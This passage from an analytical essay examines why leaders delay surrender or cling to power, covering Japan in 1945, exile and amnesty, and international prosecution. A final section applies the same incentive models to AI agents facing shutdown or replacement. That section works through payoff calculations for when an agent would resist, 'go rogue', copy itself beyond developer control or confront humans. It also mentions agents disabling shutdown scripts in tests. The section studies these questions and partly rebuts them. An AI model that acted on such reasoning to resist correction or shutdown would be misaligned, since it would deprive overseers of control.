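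The example counts only the throne, so civilian deaths don't affect the result. This is the main advantage of Bix's account. According to Hasegawa, American firebombs killed more than 10,000 people in the 11 days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima, but the government did not change course. On 30 July, the emperor was worrying about how to protect the sacred treasures that symbolised his dynasty. A government that put its people's lives first would have had good reason to surrender months earlier.

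Bix's account also helps explain why the court feared the Soviet Union so much. On 13 August Anami asked for more time to consider the American reply. Suzuki refused, because he expected the Soviet Union to take Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, if the war continued. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said.

The same fears had led Konoe to call for peace in February. Yonai said on 12 August that he had wanted to end the war mainly because he was afraid of conditions at home. He called the bombs and the Soviet attack "in a way a godsend" because they let the government stop fighting without admitting that reason. Fear for the regime can therefore explain both fighting on and giving up, depending on which the leaders think is more dangerous. The explanation is useful only if there is separate evidence of what they thought, and that evidence is thin for the emperor.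 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, did not let investigators question the emperor.

Frank's explanation doesn't require a selfish motive, because better terms would have been good for the country too. The army also had some reason to hope for them. American planners estimated that an invasion could kill as many as 40,000 of their own troops, and some of President Harry Truman's advisers wanted to avoid an invasion by softening the surrender terms. At the council on 9 August, Umezu said that Japan might repel an invasion if things went extremely well, and that it could at least inflict heavy losses. An officer who believed this might have recommended fighting on without considering his own future.

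By then, though, the emperor no longer believed in the army's plan. He told the conference that night that the defences at Kujukurihama, a beach near Tokyo where he expected a landing, were still unfinished. An ordinary judgment about the odds explains his loss of faith at least as well as fear for himself does.

### Did those with the most to fear resist most?

If fear of prosecution made leaders delay surrender, we would expect those most responsible for the war to have asked for the most protection. The table compares the council members.

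| Member | Position in December 1941 | Conditions demanded on 9 August 1945 | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | Foreign minister | One | 20-year sentence, died a prisoner |
| Suzuki | Member of an advisory council | One | No trial |
| Yonai | Out of office | One | No trial |
| Anami | Commander of an army in China | Four | Suicide |
| Umezu | Commander of the army in Manchuria | Four | Life sentence, died a prisoner |
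| Toyoda | Commander of a naval base | Four | Trial and acquittal |

Togo was the only one of the six who had been in the cabinet that took Japan to war with the United States. Anami had been in China at the time. By Croco's rule Togo was plainly a culpable leader, yet he argued for dropping the condition that might have kept him out of an Allied court.

Two men outside the council also fit the theory poorly. Koichi Kido, the emperor's chief political adviser in both 1941 and 1945, helped arrange the surrender and then received a life sentence. Konoe, who was prime minister when Japan invaded much of China in 1937, killed himself just before he was due to enter prison as a suspected war criminal. The American diplomat George Atcheson (1946) dates his death to the night of 15 December 1945.

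None of them could have known in August whom the Allies would prosecute, and Konoe may have hoped that his efforts for peace would save him. But a former foreign minister or prime minister who read that the Allies meant to punish war criminals could hardly have felt safer than Anami did. The comparison covers only a few people, but it does not support the idea that fear of trial decided who resisted surrender.

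The job a man held in 1945 is a better guide to his view of surrender. Surrender would abolish the army, while the foreign ministry and perhaps the court would survive. An officer who cared about the army as much as his own life would lose nearly as much from a negotiated surrender as from total defeat, so almost any chance of better terms was worth taking. The navy fits this explanation poorly, because Yonai and Toyoda disagreed even though both had built their careers in the same fleet, which was now nearly destroyed.

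Making peace could also be dangerous. After the war, Hirohito, Kido and Togo said that they had rejected the Potsdam terms because they feared a military coup that would threaten their lives. Bix thinks that they were lying to shift the blame onto the army. The excuse was convenient, but the fear was at least partly real. Rebel soldiers had shot and nearly killed Suzuki in 1936. In his diary entry for 8 August 1945, the naval officer Sokichi Takagi recorded Suzuki's warning that commanders might disobey an order to surrender, and a coup attempt followed within a week.

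Sudduth describes this danger in civil wars, where those who would lose from a settlement can overthrow the leader who makes it. The danger gave even ministers who wanted peace a personal reason to wait. The atomic bombs and the Soviet attack in August may have reduced it by giving the army an excuse for surrender. Konoe called the Soviet attack a gift that could help to control the army, and Kido later said that blaming the defeat on science would save the military some face.

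### Did the emperor's safety make surrender easier?

An early draft of the Potsdam Declaration would have allowed Japan to keep its emperor. Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, removed the clause, partly because they feared a concession would encourage Japan's military to hold out for more. Weisiger (2013) argues in *Logics of War* that commitment problems can lead to demands for unconditional surrender, which tend to come from leaders who think the enemy would break any agreement.

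A promise to preserve the throne would probably not have brought surrender in July. Sato advised Togo that month to accept unconditional surrender with that one exception, and Togo refused in a telegram that American codebreakers read. Togo may not have felt free to say anything softer in an official message. Hasegawa thinks an explicit promise would have strengthened the ministers who wanted peace, but that the army would still have demanded its other three conditions.

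After 9 August, the emperor's safety did matter. The American reply neither accepted nor rejected Japan's condition about him. It put his authority under an Allied commander, which implied that he would still have some, and left Japan's form of government to the Japanese people. Anami thought this too dangerous. On 12 August the emperor told him not to worry, saying he had "conclusive proof" that the throne was safe. The next day a telegram from the Japanese minister in Sweden described press reports that the United States had overcome Soviet objections to keeping the emperor. Suzuki said the terms offered a "dim hope in the dark".

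The emperor first decided to accept the Potsdam terms before he received any assurance, so the implied promise cannot explain that decision. The promise probably helped him stand by the decision on 14 August, when he could have asked for a clearer answer or kept fighting. Hasegawa estimates that an explicit guarantee in the Allied reply would have brought the surrender forward by two or three days.

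The assurances did not persuade the heads of the armed forces. Umezu and Toyoda told the emperor that accepting the reply would make Japan virtually a "slave nation", and on 14 August they and Anami were still arguing against it. They gave way because the emperor had decided. Kawabe had planned on 9 August to put the country under a military dictatorship so that the war could continue. When he learned the next day of the emperor's first decision, he wrote that everything was over. He admitted in his diary that he could not have promised victory either and was driven only by the feeling that "I don't want to say surrender even if I am killed".

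The American reply therefore worked as a partial safe exit, an arrangement that lets someone who gives up power keep something of value. It offered the generals nothing, but it gave some hope to Hirohito, the one man whose orders they would obey. How much this matters depends on how powerful he was. In a review published by the security-studies forum ISSF, Frank contrasts Bix's view that Hirohito was the real master of Japanese policy with the view that he was a figurehead, towards which Hasegawa leans. If Bix is right, the emperor could have ended the war sooner, and the delay reflects his own priorities. If he was closer to a figurehead, he may have needed the August crisis to overrule the army.

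### Anami and the plotters

Anami could have stopped the surrender by resigning as army minister. No Japanese government could function without one, so the cabinet would have fallen. He had hinted at civil war during the conference of 9–10 August, and some of the officers planning a coup, including his brother-in-law, Masahiko Takeshita, came to him for support.

Anami neither resigned nor joined them. He signed the surrender document with the rest of the cabinet on 14 August and killed himself early the next morning. His secretary, Saburo Hayashi, later said that the Soviet attack had strengthened Anami's feeling that the war should end soon. Anami may have argued for the four conditions partly to keep his younger officers from rebelling.

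Anami's suicide does not rule out fear of a trial, since Konoe killed himself to avoid one. But a man who has decided to die has little to fear from a court if his gamble fails, so the theory predicts that Anami would take one last risk. He had the chance and turned it down, and obedience to the emperor explains this better than fear for himself.

The officers who rebelled were mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, too junior for the Allies to blame for starting the war. On the night of 14 August they killed the commander of the Imperial Guard, used forged orders to take over the palace grounds, and searched for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech. They did not find it, and by morning the revolt had collapsed. Two of its leaders, Kenji Hatanaka and Jiro Shiizaki, killed themselves outside the palace shortly before the broadcast.

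## Do exile and amnesty shorten wars, and does prosecution lengthen them?

Hirohito kept his throne and never stood trial. A leader losing a civil war can rarely hope for the same, so mediators may offer exile or amnesty, a legal promise not to prosecute.

Since the 1990s, international courts have made promises of exile and amnesty harder to keep. The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, can try heads of state for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but it has no police force and relies on governments to make arrests. Dancy (2024) finds that some scholars think such courts deter atrocities at least a little, some think they make no difference, and some think they lead to more violence.

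### What a safe exit is worth

Suppose a leader values staying in power at 100, safe exile at 50, imprisonment in The Hague at 10 and being killed by enemies at 0. If the only alternative to fighting is surrender to those enemies, the leader will fight on with any chance of success. If safe exile is offered, the leader will fight on only if the chance of success is above 50%.

Exile can also avoid the commitment problem that keeps frightened leaders from resigning, because a rival cannot reach a leader who is abroad. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014), an early draft of work published later, gives several examples. Idi Amin made no last stand in 1979 and ended up living comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines telephoned the White House in 1986, and an American air force plane flew him to safety in Hawaii.

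One argument for prosecution is that fear of a trial may prevent the atrocities for which a leader would later need an amnesty. A trial can also remove someone who might otherwise return to power, and an indictment can make a leader lose foreign aid and support at home. Fear of prosecution sometimes leads a fighter to leave a war. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, cite Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader whose fear of the Court reportedly contributed to his decision to demobilise.

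A guaranteed exit creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the cost. The leader in the example might have, say, a one in five chance of needing exile one day. If exile is safe whatever the leader has done, a leader without scruples gains from any atrocity that strengthens their hold on power. If a host country would hand over half of the leaders who had committed atrocities, exile would be worth only 30 to a leader who had committed one. Such a leader would then gain from an atrocity only if it raised their chance of staying in power by nearly six percentage points.

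But for a leader who has committed atrocities, the same risk of a handover lowers the threshold for fighting on from 50% to 30%. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), is named after this trade-off.

### Pinochet, Taylor and the broken promise

Augusto Pinochet, the dictator of Chile until 1990, gave up power with unusually good protection from prosecution. An amnesty law covered the bloodiest years of his rule. He stayed on as head of the army until March 1998 and then became a senator for life, with immunity. That October, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, who was not bound by Chile's promises.

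Britain released Pinochet on health grounds in 2000, and he died six years later without a conviction. But Britain was the first country to arrest another country's former leader for international crimes. Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, warned that "all former heads of government are potentially at risk".

In June 2003 a UN-backed court published an indictment against Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, for crimes in neighbouring Sierra Leone. Two months later, with rebels attacking his capital, he went into exile in Nigeria. Its president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had promised not to hand him over to an international court. Human rights groups and Western governments then pressed Obasanjo to give him up. According to Krcmaric, some of those governments had helped to arrange the exile, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria handed Taylor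 over. Nigeria did so in 2006, and Taylor is serving a 50-year sentence.

Taylor's exile worked well for Liberia. The warring parties signed a peace agreement a week after he left, and his transfer three years later did not restart the war. But the transfer makes later negotiations harder, because other leaders saw that the promise of protection did not last. A fallen leader has little left to offer a host, so even mild foreign pressure can persuade the host to give him up.

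An indictment does not always stop a leader from going into exile. Charles Taylor was already under indictment when he left Liberia for Nigeria. If he thought there was a 50% chance that Nigeria would hand him over, exile was the better choice once his chance of holding on to power fell below 30%.

In 2011, several countries offered Muammar Gaddafi of Libya sanctuary, but he fought until rebels killed him. Krcmaric contrasts him with Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had used much less force against protesters and fled to Saudi Arabia that January. The International Criminal Court's warrant gave Gaddafi a reason to distrust any host. But it came four months into the uprising, and after 42 years in power he might have refused to leave even without it.

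Amnesties at home have not always lasted either. Kim (2024), in *The Narrowing Path*, notes that courts in Nepal, Sierra Leone and Argentina later struck down amnesties for serious abuses.

### A court that does not make leaders cling to power

In *Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?*, Gilligan (2006) uses a formal model to argue that a court without police can punish some leaders and deter some atrocities without keeping anyone in power longer. In the model, foreign governments choose whether to offer asylum to a leader in trouble. With the values used above, their choice depends on the leader's chance of keeping power.

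| Leader's chance of holding on | What foreign governments do | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Refuse asylum | Surrenders to the court |
| 10% to 50% | Offer asylum | Goes into exile |
| Above 50% | It makes no difference | Stays |

Without a court, the most desperate leaders would fight to the death if a government refused them asylum, so it would have to let them in. With a court, the government can refuse, because these leaders would rather go to prison than be killed. Every leader who would have left without the court still leaves, but some now go to prison instead of into exile, which makes committing atrocities slightly less attractive in the first place.

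Krcmaric objects that the model assumes a host loses nothing by sheltering a leader, and Taylor's case supports the objection. If leaders expect a 50% chance of being handed over later, those with a 30% to 50% chance of holding on to power will refuse the asylum that Gilligan expects them to accept. The governments also have to judge the leader's chances correctly. If they refuse asylum to a leader whose chance they put at 5%, but who privately puts it at 20%, that leader fights on.

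Krcmaric also pointed out in 2014 that no head of state had ever surrendered willingly to an international court. The rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda did something close to it in 2013, when he walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague. He had lost a struggle within his own movement in Congo and feared for his life. He fits the top row of the table, but few others have done the same.

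### Exile after 1998

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) found that leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders until 1998, but have since been about six times less likely to do so. In 1998, Pinochet was arrested and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court was adopted.

The 2014 draft uses one record per leader per year from 1960 to 2010. It counts leaders as responsible for atrocities from the year state forces under them began a campaign that deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. The analysis controls for the intensity of any civil conflict, attempts to overthrow the government, democracy, and how closely the country voted with the West at the United Nations.

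The draft's estimates for the later period imply that atrocities cut a leader's odds of going into exile by a factor of about eight, but the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 43. The range is wide because exile is rare, and a few more cases could noticeably change the result. The direction of the effect is more certain. Krcmaric used the data to estimate the year in which exile by these leaders changed most sharply, and found it was 1997, the last year before the arrest.

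The end of the Cold War is an obvious rival explanation, since the superpowers had often arranged exile for allied leaders who lost power. Krcmaric checked 1989 to 1997 separately and again found no significant difference between the two groups of leaders. But few leaders went into exile in those nine years, so this test could easily have missed a real difference.

### Do the wars themselves last longer?

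Fewer exiles need not mean longer wars. A leader who stays may lose quickly, or settle and remain in the country.

Krcmaric's draft compares how long governments fought individual rebel groups. Before 1998, conflicts under leaders responsible for atrocities ended at about 79% of the rate of other conflicts, a difference that could be due to chance. After that, they ended at about 52% of the rate, a statistically significant difference. Krcmaric concludes that the threat of international justice now prolongs these conflicts.

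But the conclusion depends on the change from 79% to 52%, which the draft does not test. Its standard errors imply that a shift at least that large would appear about 18% of the time even if nothing had changed. The later sample has only 94 conflicts. So the evidence that these leaders stopped going into exile is considerably better than the evidence that their wars became longer.

Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, studied the International Criminal Court's involvement in individual civil conflicts active between 2002 and 2013. When leaders faced relatively little risk of punishment at home, active involvement by the Court made a conflict significantly less likely to end. The effect faded as that risk rose.

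The risk of prosecution should matter less to a leader who already has much to fear at home. Suppose the leader in the example could settle and live safely at home, which is also worth 50. An even chance of transfer to The Hague lowers the threshold for fighting on from 50% to 30%. But if enemies at home would kill the leader in four cases out of five before the Court could act, the threshold is already 10%, and the Court lowers it only to 6%.

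The Court tends to get involved in brutal conflicts that were already hard to end, so it could appear to prolong them even if it didn't. Prorok tried to correct for this and the result held, but nobody can fully measure how hard a war is to settle.

Rebel leaders respond differently from heads of state. Kim followed 452 rebel leaders and found that those responsible for serious crimes were more likely to go into exile when their home country was more exposed to international justice. Kim argues that governments in these countries find it harder to promise rebels an amnesty, which makes staying at home more dangerous. These rebels also choose exile in countries where prosecution is less likely.

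Exiling rebel leaders often does nothing to end the war. Of the 91 who went abroad, 75 still led their groups from there. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar led his from relative safety for 22 years of the Afghan conflict. A safe haven can therefore lengthen a war if it protects leaders without separating them from their fighters.

Kim also blames the Court's warrants for the failure of peace talks between Uganda and the Lord's Resistance Army, whose leader, Joseph Kony, never signed the final agreement. The warrants may well have discouraged him from signing, but they did not prevent the talks, which began in 2006, the year after the Court issued them.

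### Do fewer civilians die?

Jo and Simmons counted the civilians government forces deliberately killed each year from 1989 to 2011 in 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945. Other things equal, governments that had joined the International Criminal Court killed about 47% fewer civilians. Killings also fell as the Court became more active: one more investigation a year over a three-year period was associated with a 43% reduction.

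Prison is only part of their explanation, because officials who would never be tried might still worry about losing donors or public support. In countries that had joined the court, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer civilian deaths, compared with almost no difference in other countries. More foreign aid was also associated with less killing, mainly where the government had joined.

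A government that already intends to stop killing civilians loses little by joining the Court, so joining may be a sign of restraint rather than its cause. Jo and Simmons got similar results when they matched governments that had joined with comparable ones that had not, but matching cannot rule out this explanation.

The results for rebels are much weaker. Jo and Simmons (2017) corrected their analysis after another researcher found duplicate records in the data. In the corrected results, rebels killed about 70% more civilians where the government had joined the Court. This may be partly because some governments join so that the Court will prosecute especially violent rebels. Rebels still killed fewer civilians when the Court was more active, but this association was only marginally significant.

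*The Justice Dilemma* reports a bigger deterrent effect, with leaders about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. This compares two periods, so other changes in world politics after the Cold War could have contributed to the drop.

The Court can be too weak to deter anyone from committing atrocities and still frighten leaders into fighting on, because a leader's danger changes over time. Jo and Simmons accuse some critics of inconsistency for arguing both. In the example, a secure leader has a 20% chance of needing exile and a 10% chance of ending up in prison. Once the leader is about to fall, the risk of prison that comes with exile is 50%. The threat is therefore much weaker when the leader is deciding whether to commit atrocities than when the leader is deciding whether to leave. But it can restrain every government every year, while few leaders are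 about to fall at any one time.

If prosecution cut a government's yearly killing of civilians by 47% but made its war last one and a half times as long, the government would kill about 20% fewer civilians in total. Battle deaths would rise by half if the fighting stayed as intense. Whether prosecution saved lives overall would depend on the ratio of civilian killings to battle deaths, and its effects on the rate of killing and the length of the war are both uncertain.

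### Paying leaders to leave

The Mo Ibrahim Prize offers leaders money, rather than protection, for leaving office. Ibrahim, a Sudanese-born telecoms businessman, announced it in 2006 for African heads of state and government who had been elected, governed exceptionally well and left when their constitutional term ended. It paid $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. In the threshold formula, the prize raises C, the value of leaving office quietly.

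The list of Ibrahim Prize winners is poor evidence that the prize persuades leaders to leave office. The first winner, Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, left office in 2005, before the prize existed. Later winners may have known about it, but leaders who govern well and respect term limits are the most likely to leave anyway. The foundation has also withheld the prize in many years, so a leader could not count on getting it.

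Because the prize rewards good conduct, it avoids the moral hazard of offering every leader a safe exit. But a leader responsible for killings would not qualify, and would get little comfort from a pension that an arrest could interrupt. The prize is better suited to an elected president tempted to abolish term limits than to a dictator losing a war.

### Assad, Putin and Maduro

*Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) lists Bashar al-Assad of Syria among the brutal rulers who chose to cling to power rather than retire abroad. Assad fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels entered Damascus, a year after French judges had issued a warrant for his arrest.

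Assad's flight to Russia shows that exile is still possible for such a leader if the host can ignore Western pressure. Russia is not a member of the Court and was already under heavy sanctions, so it had less to lose than Nigeria did. But his flight doesn't show that exile shortened the war, because his army had already collapsed. Russia might well have taken him in years earlier, so he may have stayed less for lack of a refuge than because he was winning after Russia intervened in 2015.

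Vladimir Putin has been under a warrant from the International Criminal Court since March 2023 for the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. An American draft settlement for the war in Ukraine, which became public in November 2025, included a full amnesty for everyone involved. The amnesty could not have cancelled the warrant, because an agreement between governments does not bind the Court. The UN Security Council can suspend a case, but it has to vote again each year to keep the case suspended.

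The International Criminal Court issued its arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the warrant cannot explain why that war began, and there is little sign that it prolonged the war. Putin was firmly in control at home and did not need a refuge. He could also still visit some of the Court's member states. Mongolia, which had a duty to arrest him, welcomed him in September 2024.

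The offers to Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela came with a military threat. Reuters reported in December 2025 that he had told President Donald Trump by telephone that he would leave if he and his family received a full legal amnesty, the end of American sanctions, and the end of his case at the International Criminal Court. Trump refused most of these requests but gave him a week to leave for a country of his choice. Maduro stayed, and on 3 January 2026 American forces seized him in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges.

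Maduro's demands suggest that he cared about what would happen after he left, which fits the theory. Trump could not have granted them all, since an American president has no authority over the Court. But Maduro may have stayed because he thought Trump was bluffing. If he put his chance of staying in power at 80%, even a perfectly safe exile would not have tempted him. There was also no war for his departure to end, so the case provides little evidence about whether exile shortens wars.

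### When an offer is believed and worth its cost

A leader has most reason to believe an offer of exile when the host would lose something by breaking it. Russia has other allies who would notice if it handed Assad over, while Nigeria stood to gain a White House meeting by giving up Taylor. The offer is also more credible if potential prosecutors have agreed to its terms or cannot pressure the host. An amnesty signed by the leader's successor is much less reliable, because courts can overturn it and foreign judges can ignore it.

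Even a believable offer of exile or amnesty won't shorten a war if the leader expects to win or has already lost. It can save the most lives when the leader is in real danger but still has an army that could fight for months. The leader's departure also has to end the fighting, as it did in Liberia. A leader who keeps giving orders from abroad can continue the war from a safer place.

The moral hazard is greatest when every ruler can count on the same offer, whatever they have done. Exile has remained open to leaders who have not committed atrocities, which gives them a reason not to commit any. Making an exception for a leader who has committed them may still be worthwhile if it ends a war quickly, but each exception gives the next ruler more reason to expect one. Breaking the promise afterwards, as Nigeria did, restores some of the deterrent but makes it harder to negotiate with the next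 ruler.

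## Would an AI agent facing shutdown or replacement have the same incentive?

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out tasks with little human help. Its developers can shut it down, replace it with a newer model, or retrain it to pursue different goals, though they can't imprison or exile it. An agent can't finish a task if it is no longer running, so almost any goal gives it some reason to keep running. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. The agent doesn't need a survival instinct to have this incentive, which *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes as a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit.

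Self-preservation, a preference for staying in operation, does not by itself lead an agent to gamble, because the agent might resist shutdown only when resistance is safe. An agent gambles for resurrection if it accepts worse odds as its removal becomes more likely. In the threshold formula, self-preservation requires only that success is worth more than complying (V is above C), whereas gambling requires C to fall close to F.

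### What would have to be true of the agent

The argument applies to an AI agent only under five conditions. The agent must have goals for what happens after its removal, and removal must prevent those goals from being achieved. Some risky act must have a chance of preventing the removal. Failure must leave the agent little worse off than complying would, and the agent must not have received a better offer that it believes.

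An agent that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has little use for anything it could gain afterwards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the basic requirements for seeking power, such as making plans and caring about results, but finds their time horizon harder to judge. Many tasks people want done are short, but some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are long, so more capable agents will probably need longer horizons. Training could also produce a long horizon by accident, if an agent meant to be harmless tried to minimise harm in the distant future too.

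An agent's goals can often still be achieved after it is removed. An agent that cares only about a job should welcome a better model taking over halfway through. Removal matters most to an agent whose goals nobody else would pursue. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, is more likely to have such goals.

Retraining might seem worse for such an agent than shutdown, because the retrained system could work against its old goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent is not irrational for failing to pursue a goal it no longer has. This shows that an agent could accept retraining without being irrational, but it may still resist if it judges the results by the goals it has when it decides.

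For the agent to have the same incentive, it must also be able to do something that might prevent its removal. A current agent may be able to disable a shutdown script, as some have done in tests, but this only keeps one copy running for a while, and the developer can still retire the model later. An agent that can't prevent this is like the president in the last months of a final term, who can't stay in office even with a victory. A more capable agent might be able to copy itself to computers outside the developer's control, or influence the training of its successor.

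Truncated punishment is stronger for an AI agent than for a leader if the agent cares only about itself, since an agent that faces deletion has no life or liberty left to lose. But an agent that cares about results in the world can still lose a great deal, because developers who caught it could undo its earlier work and train its goals out of later models.

An AI is not a legal person, so it can't go to court if a developer breaks a promise. Unless the law changes, AI agents have some reason to doubt anything a developer offers them for complying with shutdown or replacement.

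### Why the successor's goals matter

Carlsmith divides an agent's incentive to "go rogue" into parts that fit the threshold formula. C is how satisfied the agent would be without going rogue. V is how much it values the power it could gain, minus how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power. F is how bad a failed attempt would be.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent and failure 0. If complying is worth 30, resisting needs a 30% chance of success to be worth as much, but if complying is worth only 1, a 1% chance is enough.

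The value of complying depends partly on what the successor will do. If the agent's own remaining work is worth 1 and a successor with similar goals would add 59, complying is worth 60. If the successor would instead undo earlier work worth 50, complying is worth −49. How much this changes the threshold depends on whether a failed attempt to resist would also affect the successor.

| Successor | Chance needed if failure doesn't affect the successor | Chance needed if failure makes developers scrap the successor |
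|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference to the agent's goals | 1% | 1% |
| Has similar goals (adds 59) | 2.4% | 60% |
| Has opposed goals (subtracts 50) | 0.7% | None |

A like-minded successor therefore restrains the agent mainly when a failed attempt would put that successor at risk. If the successor will arrive unchanged whatever happens, the agent can gamble without endangering it. In the bottom-right case of the table, the agent would gain even from an attempt certain to fail, because failure would get rid of an opponent.

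A leader who wants office for himself, unlike an agent that cares about results, takes little comfort in knowing that the next prime minister will have the same policies. An AI that valued its own continued operation would be in the same position. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a process that could conceivably produce such an AI. People often choose things as a means to something else, as when someone eats vegetables for their health, and a system that learns from those choices may treat the means as valuable in itself. An agent that learned that staying in operation is useful might come to value it in the same way.

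Even an agent that cares only about results can't assume that its successor will share its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, so two misaligned models could easily end up with different ones. Developers could make such differences more likely by changing the training data between models. Successive models would then find it harder to work together against the developers, but the older model would also have one less reason to accept replacement quietly.

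### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, argues that a misaligned AI would usually have an incentive to seize control. In the model, an agent receives a reward of 1 in each time step while it runs. If it complies, there is a fixed risk q in each step that humans will shut it down permanently. If it confronts them, it always wins, takes a one-time penalty K, and then runs forever. The agent values each step's reward γ times as much as the previous step's, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

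Value of complying = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

Value of confronting = γ / (1 − γ) − K

The agent should confront whenever confronting is worth more than complying. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99, complying is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − K, where K is the cost of confronting. This agent gains from confronting if K is below 48.75, nearly half of the most it could earn. A less patient agent may not gain even if K is zero, because a 1% risk justifies confronting only when the discount factor is above about 0.91.

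Relying on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, Saklakov also states that almost every misaligned agent will have an incentive to confront. Not all of the paper's own examples show this incentive. If the cost is 50, even the patient agent does slightly better by complying.

The agent in the model always wins, so its choice is self-preservation and not a gamble. The model can describe gambling if an attempt can fail. Suppose confronting carries no penalty in itself and failure is worth 0. The table shows the chance of success the agent would then need.

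| Risk of shutdown per step | Patient agent (discount factor 0.99) | Less patient agent (discount factor 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | No chance is high enough |
| 10% | 9% | 58% |
| 100% | 1% | 11% |

At a 1% risk of shutdown, the patient agent should act only if it is more likely to win than to lose. A 1% chance of winning is enough once shutdown is close to certain. So the model supports the argument about gambling, but only for a patient agent in serious danger of removal.

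The model also gives shutdown a value of zero, so the agent gets no benefit from work that others continue. If a successor's work were worth half as much to the agent as its own, complying would be worth about 75 in the main example, and the agent would confront only if the loss from confrontation were below about 24.

It is also questionable to assume that the risk of shutdown is the same however the agent behaves, since developers are presumably more likely to keep a system that works well. If good behaviour cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% per step, complying would be worth about 91, and the agent would need a 92% chance of success.

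Developers could also raise the risk. Saklakov argues that if an agent would lose nothing by confronting humans, and both sides know it, there can be no stable peace, because the humans will try to shut it down first. But an agent that expects this has even less to gain by complying, so the developers' precaution could lead a cautious agent to gamble. This is a commitment problem, since the agent can't credibly promise to stay cooperative. The argument depends on the humans knowing the agent's incentives, which Saklakov acknowledges would be very hard to verify.

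### Would most goals lead an agent to resist?

Some philosophers doubt that we can predict whether an agent will resist shutdown without knowing more about its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* considers an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Gallow's conclusion that "we should not give better than even odds" to such an agent making choices that promote its survival. Contrary to Southan, Ward and Semler, Gallow does find that rationality favours preserving one's desires. Gallow also finds that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance. This counts against gambling, because a risky attempt to stay in operation usually leaves more to chance than accepting shutdown does.

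In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea of instrumental convergence. An agent that survives can do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened without it, or it can do something else. Survival therefore gives it more options and, in this idealised sense, is useful for almost any goal. But real choices usually involve trade-offs. An agent that resists shutdown may lose options it would have had by complying, and then we can no longer use this result to predict what it will do.

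Tarsney thinks an agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. Such an agent might accept large risks if it would otherwise have very little influence. This is close to gambling for resurrection, but Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chances are poor and failure would have serious consequences.

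In a simple model, success lets the agent bring about its favourite outcome, worth 1, while complying and failing each lead to an outcome whose value to the agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the chance of success is p, an agent with randomly chosen goals will prefer to try rather than comply with probability (1 + p)/2. That is 95% when the chance of success is 90%, but only 55% when it is 10%. These probabilities are lower if failure tends to be worse than complying.

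Real training does not produce goals at random, so an agent's incentive depends on what kind of goals training gives it. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are easy to please, which find most outcomes nearly as good as the best, from those that are hard to please, which find most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst. For an agent that is hard to please, C is usually close to F and far below V, so it will accept a low chance of success. An agent that is easy to please has little to gain from success and may have a lot to lose.

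### Premises that need more support

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that it would be difficult to design a competent AI that allowed people to shut it down before it caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that the main arguments for this claim depend on premises that nobody has adequately defended, though he does not deny that some models resist shutdown in some situations.

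The argument from instrumental convergence shows that survival would help an agent achieve one goal, but the agent may have several. If it also cares about human wellbeing or about doing what people ask, those goals may outweigh its reasons to survive. Predicting whether it would resist shutdown therefore requires knowing its goals and how much weight each has. A catastrophe would also interfere with many goals, which gives the agent another reason not to resist in ways that could cause one.

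The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. According to the theorem, if the agent prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, as long as the results are the same. Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on what someone has asked for. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request also gives the agent information, because people who make one urgently may know of a danger the agent has missed.

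Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation, most of those rewards may favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible because present models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. He also considers the experimental evidence too limited to support conclusions about catastrophes.

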